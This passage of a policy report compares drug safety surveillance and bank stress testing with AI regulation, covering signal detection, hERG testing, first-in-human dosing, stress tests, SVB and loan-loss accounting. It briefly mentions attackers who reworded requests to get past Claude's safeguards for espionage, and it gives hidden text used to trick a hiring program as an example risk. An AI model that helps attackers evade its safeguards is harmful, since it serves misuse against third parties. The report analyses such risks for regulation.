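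Publicity also distorts the ratio. If a scandal over some other drug added 10,000 reports of nausea to the table, nausea would rise from 5% to almost 14% of the comparison group's reports. The new drug's ratio would fall to 1.1 and the signal would disappear, though nothing had changed for its patients. Specialists call this masking. Britain's regulator, the MHRA, lists it among the weaknesses of such methods and has replaced the simple ratio with a related measure.

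Evans and colleagues tried the ratio on the 15 newly marketed British drugs with the most reports and found 481 signals for 1996 to 1998. Known side effects accounted for 70%, and the patients' underlying disease probably explained another 13%. The remaining 17%, about 80 signals, needed further evaluation.

EMA's *Validation of statistical signal detection procedures in eudravigilance post-authorization data* (2010) tested on a larger scale whether the ratio would have saved time. It took 405 serious reactions that regulators had added to product information between 2003 and 2007, and applied the ratio to the older reports. The ratio would have flagged 217 of the reactions (54%) earlier than the usual methods did, by an average of almost two and a half years. It would have flagged 79 later and missed 109 within the study period. Staff would have had to assess about seven signals for every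 reaction found early.

Seven assessments are worth doing to get a warning two years earlier, because a false signal takes up some specialists' time and need not affect the drug at all. A false alarm does more harm when it leads directly to a ban or a lawsuit. Bendectin, a pill for morning sickness that Merrell also sold, left the American market in 1983 after many lawsuits blamed it for birth defects. Large studies found no increase in defects, but pregnant women went without an approved treatment for 30 years, until the FDA approved the same combination of ingredients again in 2013.

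Regulators often withdraw drugs on weak evidence. Individual case reports were the best evidence available for 71% of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues studied, although the share fell to 35% for drugs launched from 2000 to 2008. Only 43 of the 462 medicines were withdrawn worldwide, and 179 were withdrawn in just one country. Either many countries left harmful drugs on sale or some withdrew acceptable ones, and probably both.

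### Rofecoxib and a signal that waited

Case reports work best for harms that are rare and distinctive, such as babies being born without arms, and work badly when a drug makes a common illness more common. When a 65-year-old has a heart attack, the doctor will seldom suspect the patient's painkiller.

Merck began selling the painkiller rofecoxib, under the brand name Vioxx, in May 1999. It was easier on the stomach than older drugs because it blocked only one of two related enzymes. Garret FitzGerald and colleagues had already found that such drugs reduce a substance that helps prevent blood clots but not one that promotes them. They warned that this might endanger the heart, and a trial could test that warning.

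A Merck trial of about 8,000 patients with arthritis revealed by accident that rofecoxib could harm the heart. The trial compared rofecoxib with naproxen, an older painkiller, to see which caused fewer stomach problems. Twenty patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with four on naproxen. The article that reported the trial in November 2000 left out three of the 20. Merck argued that rofecoxib had not harmed the heart and that naproxen had protected it. This was possible, since the trial had no placebo group, but naproxen would have had to prevent about 80% of heart attacks, far more than aspirin does.

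The FDA added information about the heart risk to the drug's label in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after another trial, against a placebo, found about twice as many heart attacks and strokes among people taking it. Peter Jüni and colleagues then combined the earlier trials in the order their results became available. By the end of 2000, with 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients, the combined results showed 2.3 times the risk of heart attack, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. By their account, the drug should have been withdrawn almost four years earlier. David Graham of the FDA and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

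By 2000, researchers had already predicted the harm and seen a signal of it, so better detection would not have helped much here. The company with the most data had the most to lose if the drug proved harmful, and nobody was required to pool the trials as they came in.

### Terfenadine and the hERG test

Terfenadine was a popular hay-fever pill because it did not make people drowsy. In 1990, when it had been on sale in the United States for five years, doctors described a 39-year-old woman who kept fainting while taking it with ketoconazole, a treatment for fungal infections. She had torsades de pointes, a fast heart rhythm that can kill.

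An enzyme in the gut and liver normally turns almost all terfenadine into another substance, fexofenadine, before it reaches the rest of the body. Ketoconazole blocks the enzyme, so terfenadine itself builds up in the blood. Heart cells recover after each beat by letting potassium out through several kinds of channel, and in the mid-1990s researchers discovered that terfenadine blocks one of these, which is made from a gene called hERG. The cells then recover more slowly, which a heart tracing shows as a longer "QT interval", and an extra beat during the delay can set off the dangerous rhythm.

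This discovery made it possible to test any drug for a danger first seen in a handful of incidents. Laboratory staff apply the drug to cells that carry the hERG channel, find the concentration that blocks half the current, and compare it with the concentration expected in a patient's blood. If half the current is blocked at 3 micromoles per litre and the drug's free concentration in blood peaks at 0.03, the safety margin is 100. William Redfern and colleagues proposed in 2003 that a margin below about 30 should cause concern. In 2005 regulators in Europe, the United States and Japan agreed on guidelines that made the laboratory test and a careful study of the QT interval in people a normal part of drug development.

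Between 1998 and 2000, terfenadine and several other medicines, including astemizole and cisapride, left the American market because they could cause this heart rhythm. A decade after the 2005 guidelines, reviewers found no medicine approved under them that had been withdrawn for the same reason. Companies now sell fexofenadine in place of terfenadine, and it does not block the channel to any important degree.

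But some safe drugs fail the test. Verapamil, an old and common heart medicine, blocks hERG at concentrations close to those in patients' blood, yet it rarely causes torsades because it also blocks calcium channels, and the two effects largely cancel out. A company that discovered verapamil today might drop it after the first laboratory result. Nobody knows how many useful drugs companies have abandoned this way, because researchers can't confirm that a drug is safe in patients if it never reaches them. In 2013 researchers and regulators began developing a replacement test that measures a drug's effects on several channels and calculates the combined effect.

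The hERG test also detects only one mechanism of harm, so it would not have flagged rofecoxib, which endangered the heart through a different one.

### TGN1412 and the first human dose

On 13 March 2006 doctors at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital, London, gave six healthy men an antibody called TGN1412. The German company TeGenero had designed it to stimulate T cells, a type of immune cell, in the hope of treating leukaemia and autoimmune disease. Within about 90 minutes all six were ill. Their immune systems released large amounts of signalling proteins, a reaction known as a cytokine storm, and their organs began to fail. All survived, but one lost his toes and parts of his fingers.

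TeGenero had followed the usual rules. Monkeys had tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight without serious effects, and the men received 0.1, one five-hundredth of that dose. Doctors already knew that some antibodies acting on T cells could cause a cytokine storm, and the company had looked for one in monkeys but found only mild changes. Scientists later discovered that the monkeys' T cells lacked the antibody's target at the stage when human T cells react most violently.

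An official inquiry showed that a different calculation would have given a warning. The fraction of targets that an antibody occupies is roughly

*C* / (*C* + *K*)

where *C* is its concentration in the blood and *K* is the concentration at which it occupies half of them. For TGN1412, *K* was about 1.9 nanomoles per litre, and the dose produced an initial concentration of about 18.7. The antibody would therefore have occupied about 91% of its targets at once. A dose that occupied only 10% would have been about 90 times smaller.

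In 2007, European regulators issued new guidelines saying that companies testing risky new drugs should base the first dose on the lowest dose expected to have any biological effect, as well as on the highest dose that seems safe in animals. Companies should also treat one volunteer and wait before treating the next, whereas the doctors in London had started a new infusion about every ten minutes. These rules rely less on animals reacting as people do, and waiting limits the harm if every prediction is wrong.

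In January 2016, one volunteer died and others suffered brain injuries in a trial of the drug BIA 10-2474 in Rennes, France. The first doses had caused no trouble. The injuries came when a group of volunteers took a higher dose day after day. Regulators had made the first dose safer after the London trial, and in 2017 they revised the guidelines to cover repeated and rising doses more thoroughly.

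### The drug record and AI

The table applies the four questions to these cases. It lists labels and guidelines as binding because medicines regulators often act through them and enforce them by refusing to approve a drug or a trial.

| Harm | Named before serious harm? | First serious harm | First binding response | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisonous solvent in a medicine | The solvent's toxicity, yes; its use in a drug, no | September 1937 | US law, June 1938 | 9 months |
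| Birth defects from thalidomide | No; Kelsey asked about pregnancy but made no prediction | First affected baby, 1956 | US law, 1962; German law requiring proof of safety, 1976 | 6 years; 20 years |
| Heart attacks from rofecoxib | Yes, by researchers | 1999 | US label, 2002; withdrawal by Merck, 2004 | 3 years; 5 years |
| Torsades from terfenadine | No | Case described in 1990 | US boxed warning, 1992; guidelines for all new drugs, 2005 | 2 years; 15 years |
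| Cytokine storm from TGN1412 | Yes, as a possibility, but monkeys seemed to rule it out | March 2006 | EU guidelines, 2007 | About 18 months |

In these cases, the speed of the response had little to do with whether anyone had predicted the harm. Congress acted fastest on the elixir, where the cause was obvious and a bill was already pending. Researchers had predicted the harm from rofecoxib, and patients still took it for five years. Like the AI cases, these are famous failures, so they don't show how many warnings were not followed by harm.

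Drug regulators also have advantages that AI regulators lack. A doctor knows which drug a patient took, how much and for how long. Months of conversation with a chatbot have no comparable dose, and the company may change the model halfway through. Doctors learn to recognise side effects and have an official place to report them, yet EMA still has to urge doctors and patients to report. A teenager who has become dependent on a chatbot may not see anything to report, and his parents may not know he uses one.

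Drugs also don't face adversaries like the attackers who used Claude for espionage, who reworded their requests to get round its safeguards. But people do misuse drugs, and abuse and dependence were behind 52 of the withdrawals that Onakpoya and colleagues collected. Laboratory tests of a molecule could predict only part of that harm, because the rest depended on how people chose to use the drugs.

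Some of these methods would work well for AI. AI incident databases lack a count of users, but a proportional reporting ratio doesn't need one. Analysts could compare the share of one chatbot's reports that involve self-harm with the share for all the others, provided they watched for masking after a scandal. Officials could also do as Kelsey did and ask a developer for missing evidence without predicting what it will show. European drug companies must already list such gaps in a risk-management plan. The move from terfenadine's harms to hERG testing is harder to copy. OpenAI's tests for emotional reliance also came after reported deaths, but nobody has yet shown that a model's score on them predicts injury, as blocking a potassium channel helps predict torsades.

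Recalling an AI model could be much easier than recalling a drug, or impossible, depending on how the model was released. In 1937 almost all of the FDA's 239 inspectors and chemists searched for bottles of Elixir Sulfanilamide. One of them found an unbroken bottle in an alley where a customer had thrown it, with enough left to kill a child. A company can withdraw a model within hours if it runs only on the company's own servers, but it cannot get back copies of a model whose weights it has published.

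## How have new kinds of financial risk been found or missed?

Banks record gains and losses in money every working day, so financial regulators have much more data than drug or AI regulators. They also have long experience with imagined disaster scenarios. Neither the data nor the scenarios gave adequate warning of the financial crisis of 2007 and 2008, partly because the people who designed the scenarios had copied them from past events.

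### Value at risk

Value at risk (VaR) is an estimate of what a bank could lose on a bad day. If a bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is €5 million, it should lose more than that on only one day in 100. Analysts usually calculate VaR from past returns. *Why banks failed the stress test* (Haldane, 2009), a speech by the Bank of England's director for financial stability, traces the method to the stock-market crash of October 1987. By 1989 JP Morgan's chairman wanted a report at 4:15 each day on how much the bank could lose if the next day went badly. Regulators took up VaR in the late 1990s.

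Suppose a bank gained €1 million on 50 of the last 100 days and lost €1 million on the other 50. The standard deviation of its daily results is €1 million. On a bell curve, 1% of days fall more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average, so the bank's VaR is about €2.3 million. The next day it loses €20 million. If its analysts add that day to the sample and treat the average result as zero, the standard deviation in millions becomes

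√((100 × 1² + 20²) / 101) ≈ 2.2

and VaR rises to about €5.2 million. A single day has more than doubled the estimate, which is still only about a quarter of the loss that has just occurred.

Some analysts sort past days by the size of the loss instead of using a bell curve. With about 100 days, they might take the second-worst day as the 99% figure. In this example, the second-worst loss is €1 million both before and after the crash, so their estimate doesn't change. VaR shows where the worst 1% of days begins but not how bad those days can get, which is a serious omission when losses are heavy-tailed.

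### Ten calm years

In August 2007 the chief financial officer of Goldman Sachs said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. Haldane calculated that if losses followed a bell curve, even a loss of 7.26 standard deviations should occur on about one day in 13.7 billion years, roughly the age of the universe, and he concluded that the bell-curve model was wrong.

The models failed in large part because many banks had fitted them to the decade before the crisis, which was exceptionally calm. Haldane compared British data for 1998 to 2007 with much longer records, some of them from the 17th century. Over the long run, economic growth had varied about four times as much as in that decade, unemployment five times and inflation seven times. British banks had to simulate the kind of slump that comes once in 25 years. In the 25 years before 2007, the worst fall in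 output was 1.4%, but in records going back to 1857, slumps of that kind averaged 3.8%.

Haldane also calculated VaR from the share prices of major British banks, first with data up to July 2007 and then with the crisis included. Including the crisis raised the figures by almost 60% on average and more than doubled them for some banks. These estimates treated each bank separately, but in a crisis, assets that normally move independently fall together, and one bank's trouble spreads to others. When Haldane assumed that other banks were in difficulty at the same time, the median estimate rose by about another 40%.

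The older records were already available, so this was partly a failure to look back far enough. Longer records would have made the banks more cautious, but they could not have shown how the new mortgage securities would behave in a national fall in house prices, because nobody had held such securities through one.

Stress tests were supposed to fill such gaps. In a stress test, a bank or its regulator imagines a bad scenario and calculates what the bank would lose. A few years before the crisis, British officials asked a group of bankers why their scenarios were so mild. One replied that nobody had any incentive to show managers a severe one, because if the shock came, the staff would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the government would have to rescue the bank anyway. Haldane, who was at the meeting, later conceded that the banker had been right.

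Haldane proposed that the authorities design common scenarios for all banks, since they should be less likely than banks to forget old disasters. He also wanted the tests to include the damage banks do to each other when they all sell assets at once. But government scenarios could fail too, as they just had with two American mortgage companies.

### The test that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac passed

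By mid-2008, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac owned or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of American mortgages. A 1992 law created a regulator for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to design a stress test. To pass, each company had to hold enough capital, the owners' money that absorbs losses, to survive ten bad years. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. The economist Joseph Stiglitz and two colleagues concluded that if the companies met the standard, their risk of insolvency was "effectively zero".

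Both companies reported more capital than the test required in all 24 quarters it was in force. In September 2008 the government took control of them, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the US Treasury.

Frame, Gerardi and Willen (2015), in *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, reconstructed the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, about three quarters of the companies' business. To separate errors in the model from errors in the scenario, they gave the model the actual path of house prices and interest rates. Defaults during the crisis were still four to five times what the model predicted.

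OFHEO had fitted the model to mortgages made between 1979 and 1997 and never updated it. In data from before 2000, someone who borrowed over 90% of a home's value was about four times as likely to default as someone who borrowed under 60%. By the end of 2008, they were 16 times as likely. Frame and colleagues found that refitting the model every quarter, using only data available at the time, would have roughly halved its errors during the housing bust.

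The scenario was also too mild. OFHEO assumed that house prices would fall 11% from peak to trough, but they fell 18%. The ten-year test modelled only a repeat of an old regional slump, because the 1992 law required the agency to base its loss assumptions on the worst regional experience it could find. OFHEO chose loans made in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi and Oklahoma in 1983 and 1984, and used house prices from that part of the country. Those prices rose 2% over the first two and a half years, so the scenario began with rising prices just when new mortgages become more likely to default.

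Frame and colleagues then combined the actual fall in house prices with a better model that was regularly updated and included credit scores and local unemployment. It would have shown a capital shortage almost two years before the takeover. They do not blame OFHEO for failing to imagine the full crash, because requiring enough capital for any conceivable disaster could cost more than it saves. The failure to update the model is harder to defend, though the law made updates difficult. OFHEO had to publish the whole model, including its parameters, so any material change required a cumbersome official procedure.

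The test also ignored loans that the companies had not yet made. More than half of their mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007, so a test run in 2005 could not have included them. In 2002, Congress's auditors had advised against adding future loans because any assumptions about them would be speculative. That was true, but leaving the loans out was itself a very optimistic assumption.

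### The bank test of 2009

By early 2009 investors could not tell which American banks were solvent, and they assumed the worst. The Treasury and the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, responded by testing the 19 largest. *Preserving the Dynamism and Credibility of Stress Testing* (Barr, 2025), a speech by a Federal Reserve governor who worked at the Treasury in 2009, describes the tests. Supervisors assumed a deeper recession than forecasters expected and a further severe fall in house prices. They estimated losses on each type of loan, challenged the banks' data and assumptions, and published the results for each bank by name.

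Ten banks had to raise a total of $75 billion, and nine of them raised it privately within the six months allowed. Bank shares recovered. The scenario was severe but not absurd. It assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and 10.3% in 2010, and the actual figures were 9.3% and 9.6%.

Barr gives much of the credit to the public money behind the test. A bank that could not find investors could turn to the Treasury, so supervisors had less fear that publishing bad results would start a panic. The test was also easier to design than OFHEO's because house prices had been falling for more than two years, so supervisors only had to estimate the size of a harm that everyone could already see.

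Congress made the stress tests permanent in 2010. Large banks have since raised their main capital ratio from about 5% of risk-weighted assets to 12% or more, and Barr says the tests contributed directly to this increase. But a bank with plenty of capital for one kind of disaster can still be exposed to another.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology companies and put much of the money into long-term bonds. When interest rates rise, existing bonds lose value because new ones pay more. The Federal Reserve raised its main rate from near zero in March 2022 to more than 4.5% by the following February. By the end of 2022, SVB had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on the bonds it intended to hold to maturity, nearly as much as its $16 billion of equity. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and California's banking regulator closed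 the bank the next day.

SVB had never taken the Federal Reserve's stress test. In 2018, Congress raised the size at which the strictest rules applied, and in 2019 the Federal Reserve relaxed its own rules. According to the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure, SVB's first test was due in 2024, but under the old rules the bank would have been tested every year from 2020. Since 2018, SVB had also no longer been required to run its own yearly stress tests.

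But an earlier test might not have helped. CU Times' *Fed's bank tests overlooked risk of rapid rise in interest rates* (2023) reports that almost all of the Federal Reserve's scenarios, with two exceptions in 2013 and 2015, combined a recession with falling inflation and plunging short-term rates. Safe bonds generally gain value when rates fall, so such a scenario could have made SVB's bonds, its most dangerous investment, look like a strength. The bank's own tests might have been more useful, since the old rules required them to explore SVB's particular weaknesses.

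Rising interest rates had already ruined hundreds of American savings and loan associations in the 1980s. A 1991 law required regulators to account for interest-rate risk in their capital rules, but they left it largely to examiners' judgement. After 2008, scenario designers concentrated on another deep recession, much as OFHEO had concentrated on the last big mortgage bust.

Some simpler measures did reveal SVB's problems. One rule requires banks to hold enough easily sold assets to cover 30 days of heavy withdrawals. The 2019 changes exempted SVB from this rule, but the Federal Reserve's review estimates that the bank would have fallen short by about $8 billion in December 2022 and $14 billion in February 2023. SVB was also failing its own internal test of whether it could meet withdrawals. In testimony to the US Senate, the economist Paul Kupiec (2023) argued that anyone could see from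 the bank's routine regulatory reports that it was probably insolvent at market prices. He also argued that the 2018 law had nothing to do with its failure.

Kupiec is persuasive about what the reports contained, but someone still had to act on them. The Federal Reserve's internal watchdog, the Office of Inspector General (OIG), concluded in its *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) that examiners should have looked closely at the risk from rising rates. A firm rule on withdrawals might have forced the bank to respond even if its examiners were slow.

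### Warnings from credit growth

Some economists look for conditions that come before many kinds of crisis, without trying to predict which loan or bank will fail. In 2002 Claudio Borio and Philip Lowe of the Bank for International Settlements, which is owned by central banks, studied crises in 34 countries between 1960 and 1999. They compared each country's private debt, as a share of yearly output, with its long-term trend. The difference is called the "credit gap". If debt is 130% of yearly output and the trend is 124%, the gap is six percentage points.

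A gap of more than four points preceded almost 80% of the crises, and gave a false alarm in about 18% of the other years. Because crises are rare, this would produce many more false alarms than correct warnings. If a crisis began in 3% of all years, 1,000 years of data from various countries would include 30 crises, of which the indicator would catch about 24. It would also give about 175 false alarms in the other 970 years, or roughly seven for each correct warning. Some of the false alarms were only early, as a crisis followed two or three years later. Borio and Lowe could remove many of the rest by also requiring unusually high asset prices, but they then missed more crises.

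The indicator did fairly well in its first real trial. In 2009 Borio and Mathias Drehmann reported that a version with property prices had signalled trouble in the United States before the crisis, but not in Germany or Switzerland, where domestic lending was subdued but banks had lost heavily on foreign assets. Robin Greenwood and colleagues later studied crises around the world since the Second World War and found that after three years of rapid growth in both credit and asset prices, the chance of a crisis within the next three years was about 40%, compared with 7% in normal times. At that rate, about six in ten warnings based on such growth would have been false.

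Policymakers also have less information than researchers do years later. In 2011, Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl showed that estimates of the trend in American credit changed so much as new data arrived that revisions to the gap between credit and its trend were often as large as the gap itself.

International bank regulators nevertheless adopted the credit gap in 2010 as a guide to when banks should build up extra capital. The indicator gives many false alarms, so it would be a poor reason to close a bank, but it is reasonable to use it for a milder response like this one. An unnecessary buffer makes loans a little more expensive for a few years, and the authorities can then release it.

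### Brooksley Born and Raghuram Rajan

In May 1998 Brooksley Born, who headed the US regulator of futures markets, asked for public comment on whether derivatives traded privately between firms needed stricter rules. Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or a borrower's default. Born worried that nobody could see who owed what to whom, and asked about disclosure, capital and central clearing, in which an intermediary stands between buyer and seller. The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the securities regulator publicly opposed her inquiry. They feared that the inquiry itself would cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

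That September, Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with enormous derivative positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve arranged for a group of banks to rescue it. A month later, Congress nevertheless froze Born's powers to make new rules in this area, and in December 2000 it exempted most private derivatives from regulation. The insurer AIG then sold huge amounts of protection against defaults on mortgage securities. By early 2009, as Haldane notes, it had lost more than $60 billion on such contracts. Congress required central clearing for many of them in July 2010.

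Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, presented a paper on financial risk to a conference of central bankers in August 2005. He warned that fund managers and bankers could earn steady bonuses by taking risks that rarely produced a loss but produced an enormous one when they did, such as selling insurance against defaults. Because managers were judged against each other, they also had a reason to take the same risks. If banks then doubted each other's solvency, he said, lending between them could freeze and cause a full-blown crisis. Lawrence Summers, a former Treasury secretary, called the paper's basic premise largely misguided, but lending between banks did freeze two years later.

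Rajan's warning was more specific than Born's because it described the incentive, the type of contract and how the damage would spread. Born had identified an area that regulators could not see into, and had asked for information. Neither predicted that American mortgages would start the crisis, but both warnings would probably still pass a fair test of foresight. More powerful people opposed both warnings, and they had an attractive theory that modern finance spread risk safely.

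Finance also has many forgotten warnings. The bank analyst Meredith Whitney became famous for spotting Citigroup's problems in 2007. In December 2010 she predicted 50 to 100 sizeable defaults by American cities and counties, worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Nothing close to that happened. An investor who trusted her because of her record would have sold sound bonds at a loss.

### Recording loan losses before they happen

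Accountants have moved deliberately from looking back to looking ahead. Under the international standard IAS 39, a bank could record a loss on a loan only after an event, such as a missed payment, gave objective evidence of it. In the crisis, banks could expect large losses without yet being allowed to record them. Critics summed up the result as "too little, too late". The replacement, IFRS 9, appeared in 2014 and took effect in January 2018. It sorts loans into three stages:

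- For a healthy loan, the bank records the losses it expects from defaults in the next 12 months.
- If the risk of default has risen significantly, the bank records the losses it expects over the loan's whole life.
- If the borrower is already in serious trouble, the bank still records lifetime losses, but counts interest only on the part it expects to recover.

The American standard, CECL, requires lenders to record the losses they expect over the life of every loan from the first day. Large listed banks began using it in 2020 and most others in 2023.

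A bank might make 1,000 loans of €100,000 each, expecting 1% of borrowers to default in the next year and 5% over the life of the loans. It expects to lose 40% of each loan that defaults. Before any borrower missed a payment, the bank would normally record no loss under IAS 39. It would record €400,000 under IFRS 9 (€100 million × 1% × 40%) and €2 million under CECL, before discounting future payments. If a recession then made all the loans significantly riskier, the IFRS 9 figure would immediately rise to at least €2 million.

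Some evidence suggests that the new figures are more informative. Germán López-Espinosa and colleagues compared banks before and after the switch to IFRS 9 and found in 2021 that the sums banks set aside for expected losses predicted future bank risk better than provisions under the old standard.

During the pandemic, American banks set aside almost $115 billion for bad loans in the first half of 2020, when unemployment briefly exceeded 14%, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Government aid kept most borrowers from defaulting, and in 2021 the banks reversed part of the provisions. Recognising losses early was a sensible response to the forecasts of the time and left banks well prepared, but it was a false alarm because many of the expected losses never came.

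Provisions for expected losses also depend on forecasters anticipating those losses. Francisco Covas and William Nelson of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, applied CECL to economists' published forecasts from before and during the 2008 crisis. Because the forecasters had missed the turning point, provisions would have risen sharply only after the downturn had started. The institute had an interest in this result, since its members opposed the new standard, but forecasters have a poor record of predicting recessions.

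From 2000, Spain's central bank used a rule that needed no forecast of the next recession. Banks had to set money aside in good years, based on average losses over past cycles, and draw on it in bad ones. Gabriel Jiménez and colleagues found that this helped keep credit flowing to Spanish companies after 2008. But the losses from Spain's property crash far exceeded the reserves, and in 2012 the government needed European loans to rescue several banks.

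None of these standards would have exposed SVB's main problem. Its bonds were mostly backed by the US government, so the expected loss from default was close to zero. SVB was losing money because interest rates had risen, and the accounting rules still let it leave those losses out of its capital.

### American stress tests in 2026

The Federal Reserve is making its stress tests more predictable. *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios* (Campbell, 2026) reports that on 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve's board voted 6 to 1 to invite public comment on the scenarios and models every year and to average each bank's results over two years. The averaging starts in 2028. The Federal Reserve expects the changes to make yearly capital requirements about 50% less volatile without much effect on their overall level, according to Bao's *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革* (2026), an article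 on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn.

Banking associations had sued for more openness in December 2024. Their complaint is reasonable, because the tests help set how much capital each bank must hold, and a bank cannot challenge an error in a model it has not seen. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, also hopes public comments will expose faults in the models.

Barr cast the only dissenting vote. In his 2025 speech he had argued that models would become as rigid as OFHEO's if every important change needed a round of comments, and that banks would object only to errors that raised their requirements. Banks could also arrange their business to suit the test. In the late 2010s, some bought cheap short-term insurance against a deep recession, which cut their projected losses by billions of dollars. Renewing that insurance in a real downturn would have been prohibitively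 expensive.

OFHEO's history supports Barr's worry about delay, although the new rules provide for changes every year. But a year has already passed without one. In February 2026 the board kept banks' existing capital buffers until 2027 so that it could first consider comments on the models. In *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension*, Barr (2026) dissented from that decision too and called the frozen levels outdated.

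The Federal Reserve's 2026 stress test scenario resembles the 2008 crisis. regreport.info's *Fed keeps current stress capital buffer for 2026 round of tests* (2026) lists unemployment of 10% and falls of about 30% in house prices and 39% in commercial property prices. *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the largest banks' combined capital fell by less in the June test than in any test since a reform in 2020. This may be because the banks have become safer or because the test has become easier. In a statement released by the Federal Reserve (2025), Barr had described the proposed scenario as at the low end of severity.

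Barr proposes to stop using the test results to set capital requirements and to raise the fixed requirements to compensate. Supervisors could then try more unusual scenarios without having to defend each one as the basis for a legal obligation. They have already explored high inflation during a recession and the failure of large non-bank firms, in exercises that did not affect capital requirements.

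### The financial record and AI

The table applies the four questions to the main cases. Where a rule took effect after it was adopted, the lag to the effective date is in brackets.

| Harm | Named before serious harm? | First serious harm | First binding rule aimed at it | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden exposures in private derivatives | Yes, in outline, by Born in 1998 | AIG, September 2008 | US law, July 2010 | 1 year 10 months (4 years 6 months for the first compulsory clearing) |
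| Bonuses that reward hidden risks | Yes, by Rajan in 2005 | Crisis from August 2007 | EU rules on bankers' pay, November 2010 | 3 years 3 months (3 years 5 months) |
| Mortgage losses at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac | Yes, by the legislators of 1992 | 2008 | OFHEO's stress test, in force from 2002 | None, but the test failed |
| Loan losses recorded too late | Yes, by Spain's central bank | Crisis from August 2007 | IFRS 9, 2014; Spain's own rule, 2000 | About 7 years (10 years 5 months); none in Spain |
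| Bank losses from rising interest rates | Not before the first failures, but long before SVB | US savings and loans, early 1980s | US law, 1991 | About 10 years, and SVB still failed |

Long-Term Capital Management could also count as the first serious harm from private derivatives, which would make the lag almost 12 years. The Fannie Mae row shows that the measure can mislead, because a rule can arrive years before the harm, and so score perfectly on timing, without protecting anybody.

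OFHEO ignored future loans, and AI developers' safety tests have much the same gap. They cover the current model, but customers may later connect it to new tools, and the next model may be much more capable. The banker's explanation for mild scenarios also applies to AI companies that test their own models. Staff who find a serious danger may delay a product that their colleagues' income depends on, while much of the harm from a missed danger would fall on people outside the company.

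AI regulators cannot easily copy the early-warning indicators. Borio and Lowe could count hits and false alarms across dozens of crises, but no AI catastrophe has occurred, so nobody can calculate such rates for a capability threshold. But like the credit gap, the EU's category of general-purpose models with systemic risk identifies a worrying condition without predicting the exact harm.

The largest difference between regulating banks and regulating AI is capital. Capital absorbs a bank's losses whether they come from mortgages, bonds or a source nobody foresaw, so a regulator who picks the wrong scenario may still require enough of it. Money cannot undo a pandemic or recover stolen model weights, so AI developers have to prevent such harms by blocking particular routes to them, and a safeguard against the wrong route may give no protection.

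Bank supervisors also receive regular reports on what every bank owns and owes, including the ones that showed SVB's losses. AI companies have no comparable general duty to report how many people use each system and what they use it for.

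## How could incident data and capability thresholds be combined?

Medicines regulators and bank regulators have both built systems that consider both recorded and expected harm. Drug companies list the two kinds of evidence separately, under a system that is still in use. Banks combined them into a single figure, a method regulators eventually dropped.

### Three lists for each drug

A company that applies to sell a new medicine in the EU has to submit a risk-management plan. The plan's structure comes from E2E, a guideline that regulators and drug companies from Europe, Japan and the United States completed in November 2004. FDA's *E2E Pharmacovigilance Planning* (2005), the American edition, recommends the structure without making it compulsory. A plan contains three lists, which Esslinger, Quinn and colleagues (2022), in *Risk Management Plans*, define roughly as follows:

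- Identified risks are harms that the drug causes, according to adequate scientific evidence.
- Potential risks are harms that scientists have some evidence to suspect but cannot yet confirm.
- Missing information covers patients or uses that researchers know too little about, such as pregnant women or people who take the drug for many years.

For a program that ranks job applicants, an identified risk might be bias against older people. A potential risk might be that applicants learn to trick the program with hidden text. Missing information might include how the program ranks people who stammer in recorded interviews.

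For each important entry, the company explains what it will study and why, and sets dates for reporting the results. If a drug raises no special concerns, routine monitoring is enough. The company writes the plan, but regulators have to approve it and can insist that it cover more risks, as *Number of Patients Studied Prior to Approval of New Medicines* explains.

*Longitudinal Descriptive Analysis of Dynamic Changes in Safety Concerns* (Ishiguro, Sazawa and Nonaka, 2025) followed the lists for 38 drugs that Japan approved in the year starting April 2014.

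| List | At approval | Eight years later | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified risks | 155 | 198 | 29 new, 14 moved up from potential risks |
| Potential risks | 119 | 125 | 20 new, 14 confirmed, none dismissed |
| Missing information | 59 | 55 | 3 new, 7 removed |

Companies added 43 identified risks after approval. The original lists of potential risks had named only 14 of them, about a third. Even specialists who had studied a drug for years failed to anticipate most of the risks identified after approval.

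The other 105 original suspicions were still on the lists after eight years. Ishiguro and colleagues suggest two explanations. Most of the extra follow-up studies in Japan have no control group, so they may be unable to show whether a drug causes a harm. Japan's guideline also has no criteria for removing a risk from the lists.

In 2017, European regulators added criteria for removing potential risks from a drug's risk management plan. A company may now propose removing one if the accumulated data do not support a causal link, or if further study could not reasonably be expected to reveal more. Esslinger and colleagues at the drug company Janssen applied the new guidance to plans for 22 of its products. The median number of entries per plan fell from 18.5 to 3.5, and the authorities accepted most of the changes.

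Shorter lists of risks help companies concentrate on questions they can answer. But Janssen removed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder, from its list because the disorder was too rare to study further. That may be reasonable for a side effect that doctors already know how to treat. It would be a bad reason to leave out AI catastrophes, which are also too rare to study directly.

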